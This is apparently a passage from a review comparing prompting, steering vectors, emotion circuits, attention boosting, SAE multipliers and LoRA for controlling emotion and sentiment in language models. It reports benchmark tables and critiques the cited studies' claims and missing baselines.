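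On Qwen, prompting beat the circuits by 25 points, even after the researchers doubled the circuits' strength. The abstract's claim to surpass prompting therefore holds for only one of the two models, and the Qwen results are in an appendix. The paper's suggestion that safety training makes Qwen resist negative emotions fits poorly with the table, since Qwen sounded angry in 96% of replies when told to, and its disgust circuit never failed. A simpler possibility is that the settings that suited Llama did not suit Qwen. The circuits' success also depended on the event. Qwen's sadness circuit succeeded after 96% of bad outcomes, where sadness already fitted, but after only 32% of good ones.

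The circuits may replay the model's response to being told an emotion's name, such as "anger". The six runs for each event differ only in that word, which appears in the instructions, and a simple classifier could already sort the emotion vectors perfectly at the first layer. In their summary for the ICML listing, the researchers attribute any difference between activations to the emotion mechanism because the events contain no emotion words, but this overlooks the words in the instructions. If the circuits do replay that response, they would still be useful for control, like the interventions that Heyman and Vandeputte trained to imitate prompts, but they would be weaker evidence of how a model produces emotion when nobody asks for it.

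The researchers did not score fluency, relevance, factual accuracy or intensity, and they did not compare the circuits with a fine-tuned model.

### Strengthening the instruction itself

If prompts work well but sometimes fail, an engineer can try to make the model attend to them more. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, do this with a method they call InstABoost. At each token, every attention head divides its attention among the earlier tokens in shares that sum to 1. InstABoost multiplies the instruction's weight by M before the head rescales the shares. If the instruction held a share p, its new share is:

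p′ = Mp / (Mp + 1 − p)

With p = 0.1 and M = 5, the share rises to 0.36. This counts as steering, but it can only strengthen an instruction already in the prompt.

The team tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on tasks that included six emotions. An emotion classifier decided whether each answer passed. The team tuned the steering vectors on separate prompts, trying the middle fifth of the layers and a range of strengths, and required an average fluency of at least 1 out of 2. The plain instruction had no settings to tune.

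| Method | Answers with the requested emotion |
|---|---|
| No instruction | 4.3% |
| Random vector | 3.3% |
| Linear-classifier vector | 27.0% |
| Mean-difference vector | 52.7% |
| Instruction only | 69.3% |
| PASTA (weakens attention to everything else in selected heads) | 82.3% |
| InstABoost | 88.0% |
| SpotLight (guarantees the instruction a minimum share) | 92.7% |

(Another method in the paper, based on principal components, has exactly the mean-difference vector's scores on all five groups of tasks, which looks like a copying error, so the table leaves it out.)

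The instruction beat the best vector by about 17 points, which agrees with the general benchmarks. All three attention methods beat the instruction. SpotLight had the highest emotion score, but when asked to define art in a sad voice, the model under strong SpotLight steering wrote only about feeling sad and got 0 out of 2 for relevance. With a mean-difference vector, the answer was still on topic at a strength of 0.4 but became repeated phrases about grief and loss at 0.6. InstABoost kept its answers relevant at every strength Guardieiro and colleagues show, although fluency on the art question fell from 2 to 1 as M rose from 3 to 19.

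In the InstABoost answers, the model acted sad with stage directions, sighing, sniffling and sobbing between phrases. A classifier would surely count these answers as sad, but a reader who wanted a gently melancholy answer might find them ridiculous. The test apparently applied the vectors without the instruction, since a random vector scored no better than the unaltered model. An instruction plus a vector would have been a closer comparison to a boosted instruction.

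### Cheerful and gloomy summaries

Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, did test that combination, on sentiment rather than specific emotions. Thirteen Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, summarised chats, news articles and scientific papers. Another language model wrote 100 pairs of sentences for each steering vector, one positive and one negative on the same subject, and the vector was the average difference between the two. The prompt baseline added one phrase to the request, such as an instruction to emphasise positive outcomes and optimistic viewpoints. A word list and a trained classifier scored sentiment from −1 to 1.

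For the smallest Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, the average scores on news articles were:

| Control | Towards negative | None | Towards positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | −0.30 | −0.08 | +0.27 |
| Steering, strength 1 | −0.30 | −0.08 | +0.20 |
| Steering, strength 2 | −0.55 | −0.08 | +0.79 |

Steering shifted emotional tone further than prompting did, but only in small models. The abstract describes prompting as the weaker control in general, but the results section reports that the two were equal in larger models, where prompting had improved more with size. Prompting barely affected the quality of the summaries at any model size.

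Strong steering damaged the summaries. The model first invented facts that suited the tone, such as good news that wasn't in the article, and at still higher strengths it repeated words associated with the target sentiment. Steering sentiment led to invented facts more often than steering reading level did, which makes sense because a summary can use simpler words without changing what happened. A higher sentiment score therefore doesn't always mean better control. An accurate summary of an article about a looming debt default can only be so cheerful, so a prompted model that scores +0.27 may be doing the task correctly, and a steered one may reach +0.79 only by departing from the article. Braun and colleagues measured faithfulness separately, so their sentiment scores need to be read alongside those results.

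Combining prompting and steering worked best. With Gemma-3-12B, a prompt plus a steering strength of 0.5 moved sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction, which took a strength of about 1.5 without the prompt. Because the prompt supplies part of the shift, the vector can stay in the range where the text remains coherent. The benefit shrank at high strengths. At any fixed strength, adding a prompt also damaged the text more, so the combination helps only if the engineer uses it to lower the steering strength.

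Other work on emotion and tone mostly fits this pattern. Baroudi and colleagues' task vector and Zhao and colleagues' emotion neurons both added to what an instruction achieved alone. Goodfire's Auto Steer is a partial exception, because adding a prompt to it raised the behaviour score only in the smaller Llama model.

Braun and colleagues also tried to limit the loss of quality by not steering at tokens where the hidden state was already far enough along the steering direction. This helped, but it also weakened the control, so it was mostly a trade-off. They did not test fine-tuning, which they list as future work.

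### Recognising emotions in text

Emotion recognition allows a cleaner comparison because each answer can be checked against a label. *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* compared four ways of getting seven Gemma and Llama models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, to name the emotion in a text. The texts were 9,870 descriptions of experiences, each labelled by its writer. The first method was a deliberately minimal prompt ending with the words "the emotion implied is:". The second added worked examples to the prompt, the third used emotion vectors, and the fourth trained multipliers for SAE features.

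To pick features, the researchers set each candidate to zero and measured how much the score of each emotion's name changed. A feature that changed the score for disgust by 0.8 and anger by 0.2 counted as fairly specific, and one that changed all six scores equally was dropped. They then trained multipliers for the remaining features. The figures below are averages over the seven models, calculated from the paper's results for each. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the six emotions.

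| Measure | Plain question | Worked examples | Emotion vectors | Trained multipliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| F1 for disgust | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| F1 for surprise | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Macro-F1 on EmoEvent, an outside dataset | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The trained multipliers performed best on the main data, but the emotion vectors did slightly better on EmoEvent, beating the multipliers on five models and tying on one. Worked examples did not help on EmoEvent. The vectors disrupted some models more, raising perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts ordinary text well, from 11.2 to 16.5 in one Gemma-3 model and from 34 to 61 in another. The multipliers left perplexity almost unchanged.

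Part of the gain may come from correcting the models' bias towards certain answers. The models named disgust too rarely and often answered anger instead. Amplifying the disgust features by up to eight times on every text raised the F1 for disgust from about 0.4 to 0.6 and had little effect on most other emotions. Doing the same for surprise lowered scores for nearly every emotion, because surprise features are weakly active on joyful and other texts. To check for shortcuts, the researchers removed texts with telltale words and balanced the emotions, and the multipliers still raised macro-F1 from 0.54 to 0.65. These checks rule out some explanations, but not a bias towards anger, which would persist on balanced data. Training one added constant for each of the six answers would show how much of the gain requires SAE features.

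This comparison also favours the multipliers because they learned from thousands of labelled texts, while the prompts contained only a few examples. LoRA trained on the same texts would be a fair baseline, but the paper's main comparison leaves it out.

### Why these results differ from the general benchmarks

| Study | Task | Models | Judge | Prompt baseline | Fine-tuning baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
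| *Do LLMs "Feel"?* | Reply in one of six emotions | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o-mini, yes or no | One line | None |
| Guardieiro and colleagues | Answer in one of six emotions | Llama-3-8B | Emotion classifier | One instruction | None |
| Braun and colleagues | Positive or negative summaries | 13 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | Word list and classifier | One added phrase | None |
| *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?* | Name the emotion in a text | 7 models, 2 to 12 billion parameters | Writers' own labels | Minimal question, worked examples | None |
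| Baroudi and colleagues | Name the emotion in speech | Qwen2-Audio, Phi-4-Multimodal | Human labels | Three wordings | LoRA |

The papers disagree less than their abstracts suggest. In the two studies of writing in a named emotion, a one-line instruction beat the plain steering vector on average in all three models, consistent with AxBench's results. The only methods that beat the instruction either copied or amplified it, or steered small models strongly enough to harm the text.

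Prompt quality explains some of the remaining difference. These studies tuned the steering but prompted with fixed phrases, whereas AxBench tailored an instruction to each concept. Trying a dozen wordings of "sound sad" would probably produce a better prompt than the first one.

The judges matter at least as much. A 3-billion-parameter Llama followed a one-line emotion instruction 99% of the time as judged by GPT-4o-mini, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama followed one 69% of the time as judged by a classifier. A larger model is unlikely to be that much worse at expressing emotion, so the wording, the questions and the pass mark must explain most of the gap, which is wider than the gap between most of the methods. Emotion judges also tend to count emotion words and theatrical signs. Jafari et al. (2026), in *Disentangling Emotion Understanding and Generation in Large Language Models*, found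 that how well models generate emotion correlates only weakly with how well they understand it, so a better recognition score does not show that a method will make a model's writing more moving.

Scoring side effects can reverse a ranking. Under AxBench's harmonic mean, the SpotLight answer that ignored the question about art would get zero, whatever its emotion score, but it would get full marks on a test that measures only whether the text sounds sad. The circuit study has no such penalty, while Guardieiro and colleagues report fluency and relevance alongside the main score. Braun and colleagues found that the strongest sentiment came with invented facts.

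### Cost, data and access

| Method | Data to set up | Access | Work to set up | Extra work per answer | Undoing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | A sentence, perhaps a few examples | Text in, text out | Writing and trying wordings | A few more tokens to read | Delete the sentence |
| Contrast vector | About 100 pairs, plus examples for choosing layer and strength | Hidden states | One pass over the pairs, then a sweep | One addition per token | Stop adding it |
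| SAE multipliers | Labelled texts | Hidden states and a trained SAE | Selecting features, then training about 251 numbers | Running the SAE at the steered layers | Set the multipliers to 1 |
| Emotion circuit | 480 events with six prompted replies each, and a judge | Neurons and attention heads | Testing every head and layer | An addition at one token | Stop adding it |
| InstABoost | An instruction and test prompts | Attention scores | Tuning one number | Almost none | Set M to 1 |
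| Agnostic injection | Labelled clips | Gate values | One pass over the clips, then a sweep | Almost none, or a second full run for 2-Pass | Stop scaling |
| LoRA | Labelled examples | Weights, or a provider's training service | A training run | Little, or none once added to the weights | Detach the add-on |

The usual argument for steering is that it is easy to undo, which is an advantage over full fine-tuning but hardly one over LoRA. Vectors still make it simpler to change the emotion from one request to the next, because several can stay in memory together, and an engineer can change a vector's strength partway through an answer.

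The choice of method often depends first on access to the model, and only then on quality. Some providers of closed models sell fine-tuning, so Ibrahim and colleagues could make GPT-4o warmer without having its weights, but few let customers overwrite activations. SAE methods also need SAEs trained on the model. The emotion-inference study covered only seven models, largely because few models have published SAEs for every layer.

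### The missing comparisons with LoRA

None of the studies of emotional writing here compares steering with LoRA, but the data for such a test already exists. The circuit study produced almost 3,000 successful emotional replies while collecting its activations. Training a LoRA adapter on those replies and scoring it on the same new events would show whether tracing neurons and heads works better than ordinary training on the prompted replies. The test would also need to score factual accuracy, because Ibrahim and colleagues' warmth training came with errors.

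The gap matters most for agnostic injection, which Zhao and colleagues did not compare with any other way of improving recognition, such as LoRA, worked examples or a reworded question. Its main appeal is that nobody has to name the emotion in a new clip, but this is also true of a model fine-tuned to recognise emotion. Both methods use labelled clips beforehand and none afterwards, so they are direct competitors.

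Baroudi and colleagues' speech results give a rough idea of how LoRA might compare with agnostic injection. LoRA beat prompting by 5.3 points on Qwen2-Audio and made almost no difference on Phi-4-Multimodal. Agnostic injection's best average gain, on other models, was 1.0 point. LoRA could therefore clearly outperform injection on one model and match it on another. A fair test would train LoRA on the clips used to find the emotion-sensitive neurons in Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, Kimi-Audio and Audio Flamingo 3, then score both methods on the same held-out clips, including some from a collection that neither had used.
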